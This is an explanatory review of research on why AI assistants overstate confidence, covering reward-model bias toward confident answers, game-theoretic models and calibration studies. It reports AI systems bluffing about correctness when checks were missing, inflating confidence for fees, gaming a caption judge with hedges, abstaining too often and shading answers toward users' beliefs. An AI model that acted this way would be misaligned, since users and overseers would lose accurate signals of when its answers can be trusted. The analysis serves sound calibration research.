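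Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied what happens when the listener keeps adjusting. A simple reinforcement-learning algorithm advises a receiver, and its reward is highest when the receiver acts on a number somewhat above the truth. The receiver always knows the algorithm's current policy and responds optimally to it. No stable outcome exists. In simulations, the algorithm typically sent one message for all the highest values. For lower values, it kept inflating its messages and the receiver kept correcting for the inflation. The messages remained highly informative, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium between two rational players. Repeated retraining might likewise leave an assistant's confidence inflated but informative.

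Raters know far less about an assistant than this receiver knows about the algorithm. They would have to find out which confident answers were wrong, and in Sah and colleagues' experiment many people didn't pay for that information. Discounting every answer's confidence by the same amount wouldn't be enough either. An answer at 0.9 still looks better than one at 0.7 after a rater subtracts 0.15 from both. New comparisons weaken the reward for confidence only if raters learn that confidence has become a worse guide to accuracy.

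### A contest without an outcome

A pairwise comparison resembles a two-player forecasting contest, except that a rater picks the winner instead of the actual outcome. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, exaggerating made forecasters less likely to be right, and in Lichtendahl and Winkler's, it worsened their expected scores. An assistant that overclaims faces no such penalty if the rater can't check its answers.

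Experts in a contest exaggerate because fewer rivals share the prize away from the consensus. Preference training also lacks this incentive, since a rater gives no extra credit for being the only one who is right and may find an unusual answer harder to believe. The contest result is therefore no reason to expect assistants to favour unusual answers.

Rivals also matter less to an assistant than to a forecaster, whose best entry depended on what the others were likely to submit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a higher score improves an answer's chance of winning whatever its rival's score, so the same answer is best against every rival. Some training algorithms compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. As with Kilgour and Gerchak's payments, subtracting the average doesn't change which answer does best.

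People inflate their claims when they compete to be chosen before the outcome is known. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues had senders promise a receiver a share of $10. The promise wasn't binding, and the receiver could refuse to play. In a second condition, two senders made promises and the receiver could play with only one. In the first laboratory round, single senders promised $4.80 on average and competing senders promised $5.60. In an online version with smaller stakes, the average promise rose only from $4.75 to $5.15, converted to the same scale.

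Competition had no significant effect on how much senders gave or how much receivers expected. As Casella and colleagues put it, "6 is the new 5". The receivers discounted the promises even though nobody told them how earlier rounds had turned out. But they were judging how strangers share money, which is much easier to guess than whether an answer about tax law is correct. A reward model with fixed weights can't reinterpret a phrase in this way.

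### How a bonus for confidence changes the best report

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models an expert who receives a score for accuracy but also has a stake in the decision based on the forecast. That stake gives the expert a reason to misreport. The same model can describe an assistant whose training rewards answers for being accurate and also for sounding sure.

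Let p be the probability that the answer is right, given the assistant's information, and let q be the confidence it states. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better, plus a bonus of b times q. The expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + bq

Its slope with respect to q is −2(q − p) + b, which is zero at

q = p + b/2

If this is more than 1, the best report is 1. With b = 0.3, the assistant does best to report a belief of 0.6 as 0.75, and to claim certainty whenever its belief is 0.85 or higher. Without the accuracy term, only bq is left, and the best report is always 1.

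If the accuracy term counts a quarter as much, perhaps because raters check only one answer in four, the shift is four times as large. With b = 0.3, claiming certainty is then the best report for any belief of 0.4 or higher.

The type of score also matters. With the logarithmic score, the best report solves

q − p = bq(1 − q)

With the same b, a belief of 0.6 becomes 0.67 and a belief of 0.95 becomes 0.96. The best report never reaches 1 unless the belief does, because a wrong claim of certainty carries an infinite penalty. (The two scores use different scales, so the sizes of the shifts aren't directly comparable.)

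Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) explain in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that whether a reader can undo the distortion depends on the form of the bonus. Under the Brier score, a bonus proportional to confidence moves every report by the same amount. A reader who knows the amount can subtract it, as long as the report is below the cap.

A bonus that starts at a threshold makes reports less informative. In one of Lovén and Tarkoma's examples, an AI agent gets permission to act if it states a confidence of at least 0.7, and this permission is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier score. Raising a report from p to 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by (0.7 − p)², which is no more than 0.09 for beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7. Every agent with a belief in that range therefore reports 0.7. An overseer can still approve only the agents with a belief above 0.4, but can't tell from a report of 0.7 what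 probability the agent believes. Verbal confidence may work more like this threshold than like a smooth scale, because an answer either contains a hedge or doesn't.

The formulas give the report that earns the most reward on average, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more common whether or not the model wants to be admired. For example, if a reference model states a confidence of 0.6, 0.8 or 1 equally often, and the reward equals the stated confidence, then at β = 0.1 the optimum of preference training is an assistant that claims certainty 87% of the time and states a confidence of 0.6 less than 2% of the time.

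In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced bluffing by selection alone. In one task, they trained small language models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model always received a reward of b for answering "correct", because nothing checked that answer. It received r for answering "buggy", but only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, bluffing by calling a buggy function "correct" has a higher expected reward whenever b is greater than p × r.

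The experiments covered seven conditions, using code, logic problems and school mathematics. No run that started with p × r greater than b ended in widespread bluffing. Below that threshold, bluffing took over unless the models became good enough at earning the checked reward in time. In one set of logic runs just below the threshold, all four models trained with a real checker recovered, giving the honest verdict in 68–85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. Four others received rewards at random, with the same average reward at the start, and all ended up bluffing. Checking helped because it rewarded the models for getting better at honest answers.

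In one of the logic conditions, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read the correct verdict from a model's internal activity after it had started bluffing, so the model hadn't lost the information. Selection can also make a model less willing to answer. In the mathematics condition, the unchecked answer was "I don't know", and rewarding it too highly taught a model to abstain on most problems. These rewards came from programs, not raters, and the models didn't state probabilities, so the experiments support the mechanism but not any particular size of confidence bonus.

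### Incentives from users

An assistant's incentives could also come from its users, if developers trained it to win users' trust or business. Two models from 2026 cover this case.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task alone or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The fee is less than the cost of doing the task alone, but the agent may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and claims one or the other. It earns the fee even if it fails, and the user sees the result only after delegating. Some agents are honest, while strategic ones maximise their fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is or how able it is.

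Honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium. If users expected it, they would attribute a failure after a confident claim to bad luck, so an agent could bluff without damaging its reputation for honesty. In the second and last round, a strategic agent has no later fee to protect, so it always claims high confidence if the user would act on the claim. A reward model that scores each answer separately creates the same incentive.

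In the first round, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure. If the user trusts it less, it still bluffs every time when the current fee matters enough compared with the next one, and otherwise bluffs only some of the time. Understating confidence can also benefit the agent, because a user who doesn't delegate never sees it fail. But in equilibrium, agents do this only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

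Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and gave it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well inside the game, averaging 13.9 points higher on right answers, compared with 28.5 points higher outside it.

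Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every report in the first experiment would lose 68% of the potential gains from delegation. A user who knew how the agent reported could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports lacked the information needed to recover the rest. The researchers described the incentives in the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can respond to such incentives, but not that preference training creates them.

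*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that has advertised its assistant as highly reliable, although the assistant is less reliable in the user's field. Before any questions arrive, the company chooses and commits to a rule for turning the assistant's honest estimates into answers. The user knows this rule but doesn't know whether the assistant is as reliable in the field as advertised, and the company wants the user to believe that it is.

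Honest answers are never optimal for the company, no matter how the user checks them. If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company does best by making the assistant exaggerate, because bold estimates suggest reliability, as in Proposition 6. But here exaggeration benefits the company even though the user knows the reporting rule.

In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, an assistant as good as advertised would put a weight of 0.97 on its own information, but the actual assistant puts only 0.3. If the user never checks, the best rule multiplies the distance between the honest estimate and the user's prior belief by 1.8. The factor falls to 1.19 if the user checks a quarter of the answers and to 1.06 if they check all.

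If users check surprising answers more often, the company can gain by keeping answers close to what users already believe. Cheng and Reshidi also solve the example with a checking rate that rises from zero for fully expected answers to nearly a quarter for very surprising ones. In that case, the assistant reports about 85% of its estimates as closer to the user's belief than they really are, and exaggerates the rest. This is a form of sycophancy, although the company gains nothing directly from agreement.

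*The Confidence Game* predicts inflated confidence directly. Cheng and Reshidi's assistant never states how sure it is, so their model predicts only how far its answers will lie from the user's belief. Those answers can still imply too much confidence. In the example, a user who became convinced that the assistant was as reliable as advertised would expect a typical error of 0.17 standard deviations of the prior, but its typical error would be 0.84 even if it answered honestly.

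## Do reward models pay for confidence, and does training pass it on?

Most reward models tested give higher scores to answers that sound confident, including wrong ones, and training can pass this bias on to an assistant. In the most direct experiment, researchers corrected how a reward model scored stated confidence, and assistants trained with it had lower calibration error in every comparison. But ordinary preference training has had smaller and less consistent effects on stated confidence, and some of the reward models' bias may not come from raters.

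### The same answer with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that contains 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. Before each question, they added a prompt asking for an answer followed by a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers, drawing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. To encourage calibration, a reward model would have to score the better answers higher with high confidence than with low, and do the reverse for the worse answers.

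The table shows how often three models scored the first version in each row above the second. ArmoRM and the Llama 3 model are ordinary reward models. Tulu 2 is an assistant trained with DPO, and its implied reward for an answer depends on how much that training raised the answer's probability.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer over bad answer, no numbers | 92% | 83% | 75% |
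| Good answer, high number over low number | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Bad answer, high number over low number | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Bad answer with high number over good answer with low number | 59% | 52% | 36% |

All three models favoured the high number whether the answer was good or bad. ArmoRM scored the bad answer higher in 8% of pairs without numbers, but in 59% of pairs when it had the high number.

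Leng and colleagues ran this test on 15 models, and all of them favoured high numbers on bad answers, in 55% to 94% of pairs. The prompt accounts for part of this preference. When the researchers removed it and left only the numbers, the preference weakened in most models, almost vanished in one and reversed in another, which then favoured the low number about 60% of the time. The prompt presents the number as a rating of how good the answer is. A reader who took that rating at face value would also think less of an answer marked 2 out of 10, so the reward models' scores resemble the judgments of the credulous listeners described earlier.

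### Hedges in ordinary wording

People rarely end an answer with "Confidence: 9", so this test may reveal little about ordinary wording. Fein and colleagues tested a more natural hedge, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", using questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics.

One of the five reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led a public ranking of reward models at the time. It scored a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it on under 1% of the mathematics questions and no more than 10% of the questions in any other benchmark. The bias against hedged wrong answers appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a reward model from the research institute AllenAI, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on a set of general-knowledge questions.

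Hedging often lowered a right answer's score below that of a plain wrong one. When a right answer competed with a plain wrong one, hedging the right answer reduced the rate at which the reward models chose it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for an older model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On the mathematics questions, each of the five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one more than half the time.

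The leading Skywork model penalised hedging almost as often when it ranked a wrong answer first as when it ranked the right answer first. The penalty would do less harm if it applied mainly when the model had identified the right answer. When the model ranked the right answer first, it favoured the plain version of that answer in 93–100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When it ranked a wrong answer first, the figure was 87–100%.

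Fein and colleagues also removed most of the penalty without retraining the models. They measured the difference in average internal activity between hedged and plain answers, and subtracted it from the activity that determines the score. The average penalty on hedged right answers then fell to less than 2 points in every model, and turned into a small bonus in two. Accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at about 70%, so the penalty doesn't seem necessary for identifying good answers. However, they tested only one hedge phrase and didn't train an assistant with any of these reward models.

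### From a small reward gap to a large shift

How much such a bias matters depends on the training step. Suppose the reference model phrases 30% of its answers confidently, the reward model scores confident phrasing 0.5 higher than hedged phrasing, and β is 0.25. At the optimum of preference training, the odds of confident phrasing are

(0.3 ÷ 0.7) × exp(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = 0.43 × 7.39 ≈ 3.17

The share of confidently phrased answers therefore rises from 30% to 76%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that only 62% of raters prefer the confident phrasing. The result depends heavily on β and on the starting share:

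| Share phrased confidently at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 89% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The same shift can make confident phrasing less informative. If the reference model phrases 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong answers confidently, training with the same gap and β = 0.25 raises those shares to 92% and 76%. If half of all answers are right, a confidently phrased answer is right 67% of the time before training and 55% after.

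This calculation needs the size of the reward gap, which the percentages in the tests above don't measure. A reward model that always scored confident phrasing 0.01 higher would favour it in 100% of pairs, but at β = 0.25 it would raise the share from 30% to only 31%. Near-unanimous scores also don't prove that a reward model exaggerates its raters' preferences. If 55% of raters preferred plain answers, as in the comparison datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, a reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score the plain answer 0.2 higher every time.

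In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different assistants. For example, doubling all the rewards leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. To find out how much a bias matters, researchers therefore have to train an assistant, or at least select its answers by reward.

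### Correcting the reward to test the cause

Leng and colleagues did train assistants, but first they compared existing models before and after preference training. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. One pair used Llama 3 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training an assistant against a reward model. The other used Tulu 2 and DPO. In both pairs, the ratings covered a wider range before preference training and were mostly high afterward. Five other datasets showed the same tendency.

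To find out whether the reward model was responsible, they then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves, starting from versions with only supervised fine-tuning. Their two corrections change what training rewards.

PPO-M changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues took existing comparisons and made four versions of each, by adding a high or a low confidence number to the better and the worse answer. They then trained the reward model further to minimise

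−log σ(r_better,high − r_better,low) − log σ(r_worse,low − r_worse,high)

The first term rewards high confidence on the better answer, and the second rewards low confidence on the worse one. Afterwards, the Llama 3 reward model favoured a high confidence score on 38% of the bad answers in RewardBench, down from 94%. Its ability to tell good answers from bad ones hardly changed. The method doesn't need known correct answers, so it ties confidence to approval and not directly to truth.

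PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the confidence number, scores the bare answer, and compares that score with a running average of recent scores:

reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Confidence raises the reward only for answers that score above the running average. If that average is 1, an answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 3 with full confidence and 1 with none, while an answer that scores 0 gets −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

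Leng and colleagues tested each assistant on six datasets, asking for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The table averages the 24 results for each kind of training:

| Training | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.378 | 56.7% |
| PPO | 0.362 | 59.4% |
| PPO, with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.388 | 59.2% |
| PPO-M | 0.307 | 59.9% |
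| PPO-C | 0.298 | 59.7% |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest comparison because those assistants had the same starting models, training prompts and algorithm, and differed only in whether the reward model had been corrected. With the corrected reward model, ECE was lower in all 24 cases and accuracy was no worse. This is strong evidence that how a reward model scores confidence numbers affects the confidence an assistant states.

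The PPO-C results support the same conclusion. For the Llama model's direct answers, ECE fell from 0.41 to 0.33 as Leng and colleagues raised the strength of the correction from 0.5 to 2. When they kept the average score fixed at its starting value instead of updating it, ECE was 0.46, the same as with no correction. This is probably because scores rise during training, so almost every answer soon scores above a fixed average and full confidence raises the reward again.

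Neither correction made the assistants' stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen right answer and wrong answer, the chance that the right one had the higher stated confidence (counting ties as half) was 56% after supervised fine-tuning, 53% after PPO with confidence prompts, and 56% after either correction. Most of the improvement in ECE therefore came from lower confidence overall. PPO-C also doesn't make honest reports the best policy. Its reward is linear in stated confidence, so, as with the absolute-difference penalty described earlier, the best report is full confidence if the answer's expected score is above the average and zero otherwise.

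A version of PPO-M for DPO also lowered average ECE, from 0.36 to 0.22 for a Mistral model and from 0.42 to 0.29 for a Llama model, with little change in accuracy. Further DPO training on the same answers without confidence numbers produced more than half of the improvement for Mistral but almost none for Llama.

### Ordinary training has weaker effects

In Leng and colleagues' results, average expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly after plain PPO, from 0.378 with supervised fine-tuning alone to 0.362, although they write that plain PPO made calibration worse. The assistants probably did become a little more confident, but their accuracy rose by more. Plain DPO didn't raise average ECE above its level after supervised fine-tuning either.

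The models also had little room to become more confident. Before PPO, the Llama model got 12% of school mathematics problems right when it answered without writing out its reasoning, and its stated confidence already averaged about 98%. After PPO with confidence prompts, it got 10% right and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10 every time. As in the last row of the amplification table, even a strong reward for confidence can't change much when nearly every answer is already confident.

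Lamparth and colleagues provide stronger contrary evidence. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small assistant, with GRPO, one of the group-comparison methods mentioned earlier. The reward model was the leading Skywork model that had almost always penalised hedges in Fein and colleagues' tests. The assistant's stated confidence stayed at about 0.80, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, didn't change either.

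Confidence rose only when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, stated confidence rose to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. The assistant's confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. A length penalty discourages hedges because they make answers longer. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected training toward the reward model's existing preference for confidence. The shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning. A developer trying to correct a bias toward long answers could therefore make overconfidence worse, and could miss the problem by checking only answer length.

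These results are compatible with Leng and colleagues' experiment. A reward model can directly reward high confidence scores only if the training answers contain confidence scores, and ordinary prompts rarely ask for them. In their experiment, adding prompts that asked for scores raised average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.362 to 0.388. Ordinary training might still remove hedges from the text, but neither study counted hedges.

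### Raters may not be the source

It is hard to blame raters for the whole bias. Leng and colleagues note that the datasets used to train reward models generally lack confidence numbers, so raters can't have directly taught the models to prefer a confidence of 9 to a 2. The models might have generalised from raters' reactions to hedges, or from what they learned about high and low ratings in pretraining. Some reward models also favour particular numbers on a scale, so Fein and colleagues used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in a similar test.

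Reward models can also favour different traits than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one trait, such as length or jargon. One trait was vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. On 100 questions, mostly about language-technology research, four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Their scores conflicted with the human majority's preference in more than half of the pairs. Across all five traits, the average correlation between having a trait and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

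This is weaker evidence about confidence than it might seem, because a vague answer can sound completely sure and is harder to prove wrong. The result does suggest that reward models don't simply reward bold, precise claims. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because three of the paper's own authors judged the vague answers, and the people who judged the other traits weren't those whose choices had trained the reward models.

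Accidental patterns in the training data can change how a reward model treats hedges. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one set of training comparisons happened to contain more hedges than the rejected ones. Training on this set raised the correlation between a reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26, so the model favoured hedged answers more strongly. The opposite pattern could presumably teach a reward model to penalise hedges, even if no rater had reacted to them.

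Some rewards encourage too much hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training models to write image captions. A judge checks the individual claims in each caption, and a model could game it by filling captions with words like "possibly" and "appears". The developers therefore set a limit on hedges based on the caption's length and cut the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit.

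## How much calibration do models lose after pretraining?

In the most detailed comparison of open models, average expected calibration error (ECE) on a multiple-choice test rose from 0.06 after pretraining to 0.22 in the finished chat versions. The increase ranged from 0.05 to 0.36 across six models, so the average is a poor estimate for any one model. The leading developers no longer seem to publish this comparison for their own models.

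### The first measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from the AI company Anthropic. When the prompt listed the possible answers by letter, the largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those answers were right. The match depended on the format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

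Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested versions of the same models after RLHF. These looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment, called temperature, largely fixed the problem on three different tests. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the study's setting of T = 2.5, a 95–5 split between two options becomes 76–24. Temperature never changes which option is most probable. Since one setting worked for all three tests, RLHF seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might do damage that temperature can't repair.

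OpenAI found a similar loss in a much stronger model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on the same part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams, so the loss of calibration probably came from a change in confidence rather than worse answers.

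Both of these studies measured token confidence. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked five preference-trained assistants to state a probability for their answers. Most of the developers didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. The table averages ECE over three sets of questions, covering trivia, science exams and common misconceptions:

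| Assistant | Agreement among ten answers | One guess with a stated probability | Four guesses with stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Claude 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, but only slightly when the assistant gave a single guess. Most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, which ordinary users don't do. Tian and colleagues also found that RLHF generally worsened the token calibration of Llama 2 70B. They didn't compare stated confidence before and after training, so their results don't show whether training worsened its calibration too.

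### Six models before and after

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. They suspected that some of the calibration loss came from the chat format, which labels the user's and the assistant's parts of a conversation. Earlier studies had used this format only with the tuned models, so the team tested each tuned model twice, first with the base model's plain prompt and then with the chat format.

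Tuning alone raised average ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added almost 0.03. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with tuning and to 73% with the chat format. Two of the models had almost the same ECE before tuning but ended up far apart:

| Model and version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 74% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, plain prompt | 79% | 0.08 | 0.14 |
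| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, chat format | 79% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 49% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, plain prompt | 57% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, chat format | 58% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

An assistant that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of 0.42. The tuned Gemma model appears to have been close to that. Its Brier score more than doubled even though it got more questions right, so its probabilities had become much less useful.

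In each of the three families, the larger model lost at most about half as much calibration as the smaller one. Frontier models are probably larger than any of these six, so they may lose less. But three pairs are weak evidence, and each developer trains its models differently.

This comparison can't separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning. Tuning can also include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the public usually gets only the first and last versions of a model. The stages can have different effects. In one model family tested in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the version trained with DPO was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

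Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured confidence by asking about each proposed answer. Averaged over the six models, ECE rose on every measure:

| Measure of confidence | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of the word "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
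| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models. When confidence was stated as a percentage, nearly two-thirds of the final error was there before any tuning. This may be partly because base models have not been trained to follow instructions such as "give your confidence from 0% to 100%".

The figures for stated confidence look much worse than Tian and colleagues', but the tasks differed. Tian and colleagues asked assistants about their own best guesses, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that always replied "85%" would have an ECE of 0.60 on this second task, but would be well calibrated if it rated only its own choices and got 85% of them right.

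### More confidence in its own answers

The chat format makes a bigger difference when researchers ask a model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question and a proposed answer, and asked how confident they were in the answer. The same answer appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation in one version and in the user's part in the other.

Average confidence was higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's, by 16 percentage points using the probability of "true", 18 points using percentages and 27 points using phrases. The six models' confidence in a question's four mutually exclusive options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

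The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. It was present but mostly smaller on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions, and a version of MMLU without listed options.

Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model would give the user's answers more confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was sure. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but in the multiple-choice test the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including ones it would never have picked.

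A human expert might defend an earlier answer to protect their reputation, but this experiment provides no evidence that raters' preferences cause the effect in models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it in fully trained models, and the same comparison isn't possible in base models, which have no user and assistant roles. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that base models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes those answers harder for them to evaluate. Presenting the answer as the user's improves calibration without retraining, so it is a possible remedy.

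### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Assistants can be overconfident on some kinds of questions and underconfident on others, which suggests that training doesn't simply teach them to sound confident. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) committed to their analysis in advance, then asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well.

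Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. If confidence changes less than accuracy from one test to another, it will be too high on hard tests and too low on easy ones.

Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, and the actual figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the stated probability averaged 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%.

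A straight line through these two points is

stated confidence ≈ 0.66 + 0.56 × (actual probability − 0.66)

Confidence rose by only 0.56 points for each point of increase in the actual probability of being right. On this trend line, the models are overconfident when that probability is below about 66% and underconfident when it is above. Whether a model looks overconfident on average therefore depends partly on how hard the test is. The overall gap of 9 points isn't a fixed property of these models, especially since one of the six sets asked them to judge prepared answers, about half of them deliberately false.

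A uniform reward for confidence can't produce this pattern by itself. In the earlier model of a confidence bonus, the best report was p + b/2, capped at 1. That would make an assistant overconfident on easy questions too, but these models stated 80.5% when they should have stated 92%.

There could be a bonus as well as the hard-easy effect. If noise alone would have pulled the models' confidence toward 50%, adding 7 points to every report would reproduce the line above. If noise would have pulled it toward 66%, no bonus would be needed. Nobody has measured which level noise pulls confidence toward, so the pattern neither proves nor rules out a modest push toward confidence.

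The averages also hide a large difference between two kinds of model. Five of the eleven were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval they performed about as well as the six ordinary chat models but were much better calibrated:

| | Actual probability | Stated confidence | ECE | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
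| Chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.15 | 0.48 |

Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from 2024, was overconfident by 27 points, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from the same company, was slightly underconfident. Developers generally give both kinds of model some preference training, so such training doesn't always leave a model overconfident. But LifeEval is an unusual test, and some models may have seen the life tables during training. Michael and colleagues also excluded 54 replies that contained phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of a number, so the study is weak evidence about hedging in ordinary prose.

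Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found the same pattern in three models from 2024 and showed that the models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's does. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with each answer, it got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with an ECE of 0.03. On expert-level chemistry it got 35% right, with an ECE of 0.49.

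### Frontier models in late 2026

Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, although all gave results on dozens of other tests. The developers of the leading commercial models also keep their base versions private, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison OpenAI made for GPT-4.

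More is known about when models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual knowledge and penalizes wrong answers but not abstentions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model gains by answering only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leader in early December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67, meaning it answered about 12% wrongly.

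The same calculation for two earlier models, from results that Artificial Analysis published in the spring and Artificial Analysis published later in the year, shows rapid progress:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
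| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

(Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.)

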